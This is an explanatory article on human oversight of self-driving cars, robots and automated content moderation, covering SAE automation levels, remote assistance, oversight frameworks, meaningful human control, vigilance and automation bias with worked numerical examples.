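# Human Oversight of Autonomous Vehicles, Robots and Automated Content Moderation

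## What does it mean to supervise an autonomous system?

Human oversight of an automated system is the assigned work of monitoring it and intervening to reduce the harm it may cause. Cars that steer themselves, robots in warehouses and hospitals, and software that removes social media posts all take many actions in a row without waiting for a person. Companies and lawmakers still assign people to oversee them, such as a driver behind the wheel, an employee at a distant desk, a robot operator, or a content reviewer. Anyone assigned this work is a supervisor, though the work itself can vary greatly.

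A driver on a motorway switches on a feature that both steers and controls speed. The car holds its lane and keeps its distance from the lorry in front, so for long stretches the driver's hands and feet have nothing to do. But SAE (2022), the standards body for vehicle engineers, says in a plain-language chart of driving features that the driver "must constantly supervise". If the car drifts towards the barrier, the driver has to steer it back.

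At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and there was no crash. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the incident.

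A content reviewer at a social media company opens the next item in a queue, a video that software has flagged as a probable threat of violence and proposed removing. The reviewer watches it, agrees, and presses a button to remove it from the site.

### Monitoring and intervening

In 2025, researchers from computing, psychology, law and philosophy met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work out what these jobs have in common. The resulting framework paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines human oversight as a deliberate activity by one or more people that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. These people monitor what the system does and produces, and intervene when their professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it.

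Monitoring, on this definition, means observing the system against a benchmark, such as a legal standard or a performance threshold. To intervene, a supervisor may trigger an emergency stop, correct an output, halt a process, flag a case or pass it to someone senior, and a developer may retrain the whole system. The most direct intervention is an override, a human action that stops, reverses or replaces what the system is doing or has decided. Supervision needs both monitoring and the ability to intervene, since a person who can't observe the system can only guess when and how to act. Each also requires information, skill and authority.

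Oversight must also be "deliberate", which means that an organisation has to give someone the task and train that person for it. A passenger who shouts at the sight of a cyclist may well prevent a crash but is not a supervisor. One person can hold two roles at once, as the driver on the motorway does by both using the steering feature and supervising it.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they describe increasingly demanding ways to reduce it. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. Error detection is harder because the person has to notice inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. The most ambitious goal is synergy, where people leave good outputs alone and correct bad ones so reliably that human and machine together do better than either would alone.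 Human input can also introduce errors. In Austin, for example, the car had already stopped for the bus, and it moved off after a person answered.

### Approving, watching and answering

The scenes differ in who has to notice that something is wrong.

The reviewer must approve each action before the software takes it. If the software flags a video for removal, the video stays up until a person confirms. Engineers often call this keeping a "human in the loop". It ensures that someone looks at every proposed action, but it adds delay. An hour's delay can be acceptable when removing a video, despite some harm to the people who see it in the meantime, but a car at motorway speed has to brake without waiting for approval.

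The driver watches and may intervene, an arrangement often called "human on the loop". The machine acts unless the person stops it, so a driver who does nothing has in effect consented. The driver also has to notice failures that come without warning.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistants respond only to specific requests for information from its cars and do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles. After each request, they return to a pool to await the next. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. With so few assistants, the software has to detect when a car needs help. If a car misreads a street without registering any uncertainty, nothing prompts it to send a request, and no assistant will look at that street until something has gone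 wrong.

Real services mix these arrangements. In February and March 2026, several developers of driverless vehicles, including Aurora (2026), answered written questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. May Mobility, which also replied, wrote that its agents can suggest driving choices, or approve choices proposed by the vehicle that may take it outside its pre-approved behaviour. Human approval applies only to the few decisions that reach an agent.

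### The SAE levels

For cars, the supervisor's task depends largely on the level of automation. SAE (2021) defines six levels in its J3016 standard, based on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and reacts to it, and who takes over when something fails.

| Level | What the system does while engaged | Who must watch the road | Who must respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Warns or helps for a moment at most | Driver | Driver |
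| 1: Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Driver | Driver |
| 2: Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3: Conditional automation | Drives, under stated conditions | System | A person ready to take over |
| 4: High automation | Drives, under stated conditions | System | System |
| 5: Full automation | Drives wherever a typical driver could | System | System |

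The driver on the motorway is using a Level 2 feature. SAE uses the verb "supervise" only for Levels 1 and 2. As in the Dagstuhl definition, it means that the driver both monitors the feature and responds when it does something inappropriate. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, takes over the monitoring. The system may be limited to stated conditions, such as fair weather, low speed, daylight or a mapped part of one city.

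At Level 3, the person may look away from the road but must respond to a request to take over, and to any failure that is obvious from the driver's seat. SAE expects the person to take over without a prompt if a front tyre bursts and drags the car sideways, but not to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror. At Level 4, the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as a halt at the roadside, even if no one responds to its request for help. Safety may therefore depend on the person's response at Level 3, while at Level 4, if the design works, the response only affects whether the trip continues.

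The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not the car, so one journey can involve several levels. The manufacturer assigns the level through the feature's design and the instructions to the user, and a road test cannot establish it. SAE describes the levels as technical rather than legal. They define who is supposed to do what, not who is liable.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

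A person outside a driverless car can help it by driving it or by advising it. In remote driving, the person controls the vehicle's motion in real time and has authority to overrule the automated system on steering, braking and acceleration. In remote assistance, the person sends information or advice and the vehicle continues to drive itself. SAE gives the example of a car that stops for an object in its lane. The remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car it is safe to drive over.

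Whether a remote human steers a vehicle or only instructs it can change the vehicle's level of automation. An interview about the SAE standard in the organisation's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), gives the example of a driverless vehicle that needs human help with a passing manoeuvre. The vehicle is Level 3 if someone in the operations centre steers it past with a joystick, but Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre. The industry's best-practice guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, AVSC (2023), likewise limits remote assistance to guidance without direct control.

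Companies differ in how much direct control they give remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its specialists cannot drive a truck remotely. Tesla told him that its remote staff can take direct control as a last resort, starting at 2 mph or less and never going above 10 mph. Waymo said it does not use remote drivers but has a tool specially trained staff could use to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

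Official definitions differ on how to classify a person who only monitors a vehicle. For BSI (2023), the British standards body, a remote driver includes anyone who monitors the road from beyond line of sight "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention", even if that person never touches a control. Its definition from a year earlier depended instead on whether the person could perform the driving task. Australia's National Transport Commission, in *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* (2024), uses "remote monitoring" for a much more limited role, overseeing a vehicle's condition, occupants and cargo. Under its definitions, a person who checks and confirms a route that the system suggests counts as an assistant. To understand a job with "monitoring" in its title, one therefore needs to know what the person must do on seeing a hazard.

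The safety researcher Philip Koopman thinks the companies make too much of the distinction between remote drivers and remote assistants. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the issue is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. He is right that advice can have the same consequences as control. Waymo says its cars can reject an assistant's suggestion, but the car in Austin acted on a wrong one-word answer. The distinction is still useful because the two jobs fail in different ways. A remote driver who loses the video link loses control of a moving vehicle, whereas a car whose assistant loses the link can still drive itself. But an assistant who misreads an image can send a working car past a school bus.

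Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the fleets rely on such advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

### How a score becomes a decision

On a social media platform, software decides which posts a reviewer will see. A classifier scores how likely a post is to break a given rule, say from 0 to 1, and a company can use two thresholds to turn that score into a decision. Suppose that for threats of violence the thresholds are 0.95 and 0.60. The software automatically removes a post that scores 0.97, sends one that scores 0.70 to a reviewer, and takes no action on one that scores 0.20. If the company lowers the upper threshold to 0.90, the software removes more posts without human review. If it raises the lower threshold to 0.70, the review queue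 gets shorter, but more harmful posts stay up unreviewed. These numbers are illustrative, but the trade-off is general, because the classifier sends reviewers only the posts that score between the thresholds. In the sequence that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes, a post is typically published within seconds of being submitted, and this sorting happens afterward. An earlier check blocks uploads that match a database of known violating material, and user reports can bring a post to a reviewer when the classifier has missed it.

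### Single cases, patterns and compliance

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, partly because a reviewer who sees one video at a time cannot tell whether the classifier flags one group's posts more readily than another's. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, ideally before they do harm. This is the layer where drivers, remote assistants and reviewers work. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases. Its remedies are slower and larger in scale, with developers recalibrating or retraining the system, or managers changing the task around it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. They define this layer as real-time monitoring too, but their own example, a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order the retraining of a model, seems much slower.

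The layers depend on each other. A reviewer can override the same false alarm each time it appears, but only someone with access to the classifier can stop it from recurring, and that person may not know about the problem unless the reviewer reports it.

The Austin school bus incidents involved people at every layer of oversight. The assistant's "No" was real-time oversight, done poorly. A month earlier, on 10 December 2025, Waymo had told the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, which is a systemic intervention. The regulator had opened a preliminary evaluation of the incidents that October, and the NTSB also began an investigation. Both agencies are public bodies outside the company, so they do not quite fit the role of compliance officer that Gaube and colleagues have in mind, but they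 too were checking conduct against a rule, the Texas law on stopped school buses.

### Nominal and practical oversight

Oversight is practical if it improves outcomes, and nominal if it exists in a rule or a job description but seldom changes them. An organisation can fill all of its oversight posts and still get the outcomes it would have had without them.

The SAE standard J3016 deliberately defines a person's "role" as what the design expects of them, whatever they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, so the car nominally still has a supervisor. That driver could act but does not. Gaube and colleagues warn of a different failure, an "illusion of human control", in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but does not give them the means, so even fully attentive supervisors might be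 unable to prevent it.

A description of a supervisor's job cannot show whether the oversight is practical or only nominal. X's *DSA Transparency Report*, published under the European Union's Digital Services Act, describes extensive training, refresher courses and tools for human reviewers, along with a complaints process for errors. This shows that the job exists and that the company has put resources into it. Evidence that reviewers make a difference has to come from outcomes, such as the reversal rate, which is the share of reviewed or appealed decisions that someone changes. A supervisor who almost never intervenes may have stopped paying attention, or may be watching a machine that is almost never wrong. Distinguishing between the two requires checking how many errors there were to catch.

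## What does a supervisor need in order to prevent harm?

Even an attentive supervisor may lack the means to prevent harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a supervisor must meet four conditions to be effective. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. Fitting intentions mean that the supervisor wants to reduce the risk.

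### How each condition fails

A worker sees a factory robot's arm swinging towards a colleague and hits the stop button, but the button is broken. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a "pseudo-option", because it only seems to give the worker causal power. They say the same of supervisors' actions that a workplace routinely ignores. A working button that halts the whole production line is a real option, even though pressing it may be expensive.

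Content moderators can lack the epistemic access they need to prevent harm. Suppose a post contains a phrase that is a threat in one city's slang. A reviewer who has never heard the phrase leaves the post up, even though they are able to remove it. Supervisors don't need complete knowledge, but they need enough for the job, which can include knowledge of a culture as well as the software.

A supervisor also needs self-control. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that most people's minds would wander. One of the cars stops across a tram line. The supervisor can see the problem on the screen and has a way to help, but is distracted by thoughts of dinner. Exhaustion and alcohol can also undermine self-control. A split-second reflex still counts as self-control if the person meant to do the job and follows through.

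A supervisor can have the wrong intentions without any malice. A reviewer who has to write a report after every override may see that the software has flagged a harmless joke and still confirm the removal to avoid the report. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can also reward people for accepting a machine's output quickly.

Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what make a person morally responsible for an outcome, according to many philosophical accounts. Sterz and colleagues therefore sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, a company that gives its supervisors a stop button that doesn't work has no moral grounds for blaming them afterwards. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link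 between themselves and a drone crash. This is evidence of how supervisors feel about their part in an accident, but it doesn't show whether a real choice would have prevented more crashes.

A supervisor can meet each of the four conditions to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each is enough for a given job. The list is more useful for identifying what a supervisor lacks than for certifying that they have everything they need.

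### From the cue to the action

The four conditions describe the supervisor. To find where oversight of a particular failure breaks down, one has to follow the failure through time. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as detecting a signal, in which supervisors gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene, and they name five preconditions for success. For example, a driver may be using partial automation when the system loses the lane marking at some roadworks and the car begins to drift towards the barrier.

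A supervisor needs information about the system's state as well as its surroundings. For example, a driver supervising an automated car can see a barrier through the windscreen, but can't see that the software has lost track of the lane marking. Unless the dashboard shows this, the driver has no cue until the car changes course.

The driver then has to notice that something is wrong. A small grey icon is easy to miss, and so is the car's slow drift if the driver is looking at a phone.

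The supervisor must next interpret the cue. A driver who has watched the car handle many bends may mistake the drift for the start of another bend. People's experience, their expectations and how harmful they think a false alarm would be all affect how they interpret a cue.

The driver must also be able to act. For Gaube and colleagues, this ability includes authority, skill and willingness, along with coordination when several people share the work. A driver alone in a car has full authority, but a remote worker might need a shift manager's permission to intervene.

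Finally, the intervention has to be feasible, meaning that some available action would still prevent the harm. For example, turning the wheel is enough to avoid a barrier a metre away, but not one a few centimetres away.

Gaube and colleagues link monitoring broadly to epistemic access, and intervention to causal power. Step by step, the match is less tidy:

| Precondition | Question about the drifting car | Conditions it depends on |
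|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Does anything show that the car has lost the lane? | Epistemic access |
| The person notices it | Is the driver paying attention? | Epistemic access, self-control, fitting intentions |
| The person interprets it | Does the driver recognise a fault? | Epistemic access |
| The person is able to act | Does the driver have the authority, skill and will to steer? | Causal power, fitting intentions |
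| The intervention is feasible | Will steering still work? | Causal power |

Self-control has no row of its own because it can affect nearly all the others. A driver who is half asleep may fail to notice the car drifting, misjudge the drift, or steer too late.

### A worked chain

Some illustrative numbers show how quickly small losses add up. Suppose that a system fails 1,000 times. A cue is available in 90% of the failures. The supervisor notices 70% of those cues, reads 90% of the noticed ones correctly, has authority to act in 95% of the cases read correctly, and acts in time in 60% of what remains:

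0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 0.32

The supervisor prevents about 32% of the failures, although no single step succeeds less than 60% of the time.

| Step | Success rate | Failures still on course for prevention | Failures prevented if this step alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue available | 90% | 900 | 359 |
| Noticed | 70% | 630 | 462 |
| Read correctly | 90% | 567 | 359 |
| Authority to act | 95% | 539 | 340 |
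| Acted on in time | 60% | 323 | 539 |

Faster action helps most. Perfect timing would prevent all of the roughly 215 failures caused by late action, while perfect noticing would prevent fewer than 140 of the 270 caused by poor noticing, because a case rescued by better noticing still has to get through every later step, and 40% of the cases that reach the last step fail there. When success rates are multiplied together, as they are here, the step with the lowest rate always has the most room for improvement, wherever it comes in the sequence. An organisation that responds to an accident by giving its supervisors full authority to stop the machine would gain less than two percentage points. It would gain more by making the machine slow down or warn people earlier.

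Multiplying the rates is valid because each one applies only to the cases that got through the step before, but changing one rate can change the others. Suppose a louder alarm raises noticing from 70% to 90%, but drivers catch the extra cues so late that they can act in time on only 30% of them. If the other rates stayed the same, drivers would prevent 42% of failures, but they actually prevent 37%. Adding more warnings can even reduce noticing, because a crowded display makes the important one harder to spot.

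Fatigue also links the steps. Sterz and colleagues note that knowledge and the power to act often depend on self-control, so a tired supervisor tends to do worse at several steps at once. Missed failures then cluster on the nights when the supervisor is tired, and protection that averages 32% over a year may be close to zero at four in the morning.

The chain also doesn't account for unnecessary interventions. A driver who braked hard every few minutes might score well on it while endangering the people behind. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may override a system just to feel needed.

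### Tracking and tracing

Some researchers ask whether anyone controls the system as a whole, rather than what a single supervisor needs. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it attracted wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. The paper adapted them from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

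A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons or facts did. A system can perform well in familiar situations without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies. It sorted new photographs correctly, but only because it had learned to detect snow, which was in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

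Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although they all mean well, none of them is in a position to prevent the mistake.

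Naming someone as responsible doesn't give them the ability to prevent harm. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Tracing responsibility for the crash to the driver would require that the driver had the training and capacity for the role, and that the vehicle's design made it practical to act.

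### Testing a driverless taxi

Some driverless taxis, like Waymo's, have remote staff who answer the cars' requests but do not watch any car continuously. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect an automated car to follow all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but not the whims of a passenger in a hurry. A taxi could do this with nobody watching, because lawmakers' and engineers' reasons can shape its behaviour through the software. But when the car sends no request, the software has to track those reasons without help from the staff.

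In Austin, state law gave a clear reason to stay behind the school bus, but the car drove on after the assistant answered wrongly. The car and the assistant are both part of the system, so the system did not track the reason here. One lapse isn't decisive, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only reasonable reliability. But this one came a month after Waymo announced a recall over such incidents, so it is doubtful that the system tracks such reasons reliably, at least for stopped school buses.

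Tracing is harder to judge from outside. The passenger has neither the knowledge nor the role needed to satisfy it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes Waymo's design as shifting responsibility to remote human monitors, which overstates the assistants' role. An assistant can be responsible for a reply to a prompt, but hardly for what happens on a street that never appeared on the screen. The best candidate for tracing is someone senior at the company who knows where the software is weak and is responsible for the decision to run it in that city. If the engineers have the knowledge but an overconfident operations manager has the responsibility, the taxi fails the test in the same way as the weapon.

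*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to score tracing out of 5. Assessors rate everyone involved on four aspects: operational control, involvement, understanding of the system, and understanding of their own moral responsibility. They keep the highest rating anyone gets for each aspect, and the lowest of those four is the final score. A car that either a human or a computer could drive got 5 for control, 4 for involvement and 2 for each kind of understanding, so its final score was 2. The team left remotely supervised taxis for later research.

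The method has a weakness when applied to a taxi company. If an engineer scores 5 for understanding and 1 for responsibility, and a manager scores the opposite, the result is top marks for both aspects, even though this split counts as a failure in the 2018 account.

*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* reports the objection that tracking confuses what people want or intend with facts that count for or against an action. A child on a crossing is a reason for anyone to brake, so a taxi that brakes for the child does not show whose control it is under. Kozlovski adds that reasons do not always single out one best action. For example, there may be no right answer for a taxi to track when it must either drop off a late passenger on a busy road or lose two minutes finding a quieter one. These objections weaken tracking more as a way of assigning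 responsibility than as a test of behaviour, because we can see that the car should have waited for the bus without a theory of reasons.

### A person in the moment, or limits set in advance?

Both conditions allow people to control a machine from far away, which not everyone accepts. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of the weapons debate, Peter Asaro holds that a human operator has to decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda holds that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures beforehand, since they will then deploy a weapon only where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can be remote in time and space, but they doubt that procedures are enough. Requiring a commander to judge a weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law and its exposure to tampering does not give the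 commander the understanding needed to do so.

The same disagreement arises over autonomous vehicles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control if it had a separate lane where it never met any. *Meaningful human control* (2021) goes further by making explicit limits a requirement for any such system, including moral limits on where and how it may operate. On this view, designers and regulators also control the vehicle. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes them as acting on it from a distance.

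*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) examines a proposal from the philosophers Nyholm and Smids to give up on full automation in cities and hand difficult encounters to a human driver. The argument for this is that a driver can judge when breaking a rule is justified and can explain the choice to a court. But Mecacci and colleagues point out that an organisation can nominally put people in control while expecting more of their attention than they can give. Drivers with too little to do lose concentration, and a sudden handover then gives them too much to take in.

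How much a live supervisor adds depends largely on how much time they have. If a hazard leaves only one second to respond, a supervisor will almost never prevent the harm, so low speeds or separate lanes have to provide the protection. When a stopped car requests guidance, the supervisor may have minutes, and their judgement can help. The best argument for keeping people involved is that designers cannot foresee everything, and built-in limits protect only against what designers foresaw or allowed for. Even when something unforeseen happens, a supervisor can help only if some cue reaches them.

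A service can combine the approaches. Calvert takes three forms of control from the weapons literature: people can confine a system to set conditions, reserve every critical decision for themselves, or watch throughout and intervene when necessary. Limits can also apply to the supervisor. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a study of an interface for remote operators, argues that an operator should sometimes be able to overrule a vehicle, but should not be able to send it through a puddle too deep for its operating limits. In Austin, a similar rule that kept the car still unless it could rule out active signals for itself would have made the assistant's error harmless, though the car would sometimes have waited needlessly behind parked buses.

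### What supervisors ask for

Designers have only recently begun asking supervisors what would help them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops with twelve people who had experience grading in psychology or computer science. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading every answer themselves but soon found this unworkable, and many ended up feeling frustrated, bored or useless.

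The participants said they needed to know their role and responsibilities, and to understand the AI system's strengths, weaknesses and reasoning. They also wanted to contribute something that mattered, such as saving a student from being failed unfairly, and to discuss odd cases with colleagues. Their paper prototypes sorted answers by the system's confidence and set borderline grades apart. Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it drew them back into grading. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny answers.

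Some of these wishes conflict with what effective supervision requires. Participants also considered giving up direct correction of grades to keep their role clear, which would reduce their causal power. Reviewing the least confident grades first is sensible when time is short, but it draws attention away from the system's high-confidence mistakes, which it is least likely to flag. Sterz and colleagues suggest that supervisors form their own view before they see a machine's answer, so that it doesn't sway them. At 15 seconds per answer, that would mean the complete re-grading that participants had just failed to manage, though it could work for a small sample.

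The workshops recorded what a few people wanted in a task with no emergencies, but did not test whether the prototypes helped anyone catch more errors. For vehicles, *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) asked experts to describe how remote driving should work. In their preferred sequence, the vehicle requests support, and the operator can assess the situation before taking over a car that has already reached a safe state. One expert stressed that the service would make money only if operators spent their waiting time on other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. That saves wages, but each request then interrupts an operator, who has to set aside another task and work out what is happening on an unfamiliar street.

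## How do people respond to a machine that is usually right?

Even a supervisor with good information, full authority and plenty of time has to notice that something is wrong, and this gets harder as the machine gets better. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) traced the difficulty to how engineers divide up the work. In process industries such as chemicals and power, they automated whatever they could and left operators an arbitrary collection of the tasks they couldn't. Operators usually still had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

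People are bad at monitoring automation and at taking over when it fails, partly because the automation takes away their practice. An operator who no longer runs the process by hand gets worse at judging how far and how fast to adjust it. A former expert may therefore be a novice again when the automation fails, just as the process is behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual. Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. In manually run plants, some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over from a computer in a hurry doesn't have that time. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants at the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

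A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks an operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow the calculation as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A control system can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks, for example, a controller may keep opening a valve to maintain the flow, and the reading stays normal until the valve is fully open.

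### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

Bainbridge's evidence on monitoring came from the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had investigated why radar operators missed signals during long wartime watches. In Mackworth's best-known experiment, people watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. After the first half-hour they missed noticeably more of the jumps. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so an alarm is needed. But then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes try to keep operators alert by making them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

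In Mackworth's task, anyone who looked away for a second could miss the signal for good. A content reviewer's task is easier in this respect, because the video stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance tasks, where signals are brief, and screening tasks such as reading mammograms. But in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in the laboratory that people searching images miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, even with no time limit.

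Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect among specialists at work. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers and everyone knew it was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

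Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. This was hard to avoid, since radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer. But the other differences should mostly have helped the radiologists in the clinic, where they believed that a patient's health depended on their answer.

The effect also seems to depend on how rare each kind of target is. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the psychologist Stephen Mitroff describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If supervisors behave the same way, someone who often corrects a machine's common mistakes may still miss an unusual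 one.

### One error in a thousand

Inattention explains only part of this. Even a perfectly attentive person has reason to object less often when errors are rare, as a calculation with illustrative numbers shows.

Suppose that a machine makes one error in every 1,000 outputs, and that a reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound outputs. Over 100,000 outputs, the reviewer catches 80 of the 100 errors but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 sound outputs, so fewer than 2% of the reviewer's objections are right. If half of the outputs were wrong, 94% of the same reviewer's objections would be right.

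Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's skill from their caution, describes what the reviewer can do about it. Each output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Errors give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, so the reviewer needs a threshold above which to object. Skill is the distance between the two averages, which psychologists write as d′. If both ranges follow a normal curve of the same width, then

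d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound outputs flagged)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Here d′ = 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. Raising the threshold leaves d′ unchanged but reduces both the false alarms and the catches:

| Sound outputs wrongly flagged | False alarms per 100,000 outputs | Errors caught, out of 100 | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
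| 5% | 4,995 | 80 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 999 | 56 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 27 | 21% |
| 0.003% | 3 | 6 | 68% |

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. To keep the total cost as low as possible, the reviewer should object only when an impression is more likely to come from an error than from a sound output by a factor of at least

(sound outputs ÷ errors) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

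If both mistakes are equally bad, the factor is 999, and the reviewer ends up in the bottom row of the table, catching six errors in 100. The top row is the best choice only if a miss is about 370 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true of a car heading for a pedestrian. But reviewers feel the consequences they face themselves, and each false alarm may mean writing a report or annoying a colleague, while a missed error may never be discovered. A reviewer who is told 62 times that the machine was right for each time they are told it was wrong will probably learn not to object.

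The more accurate a machine is, the less reason a reviewer has to object to its output. If the machine makes one error in every 100 outputs, a reviewer who weighs missed errors and false alarms equally would catch 27% of the errors. Over 100,000 outputs, about 730 of the 1,000 errors would get through. If the machine makes one error in every 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would catch only 6%, and about 94 of the 100 errors would get through. The public is much safer with the more accurate machine, but the reviewer adds almost nothing to that safety.

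Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically reduces both correct detections and false alarms, as a higher threshold would, and that people also stop searching sooner. The mammogram results suggest both effects. The false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. By the formula above, the radiologists' d′ was about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, so they may have become worse at telling the cases apart as well as more reluctant to report cancer. With only 50 cancers, this is weak evidence. The distinction matters for remedies because rewards and penalties can change a person's threshold but cannot recover details missed in a hurried search.

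### Errors of omission and commission

Many supervisors also receive the machine's assessment of the situation. This can produce automation bias, the tendency, despite contrary evidence, to follow a machine's output or to miss a problem it did not flag. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment on this bias that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999.

Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on the map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction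 for another six.

The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, against 3% for the students without one. Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it is called an error of omission. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction without checking it, or in spite of other evidence. The students with the aid followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the gauges or the map. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

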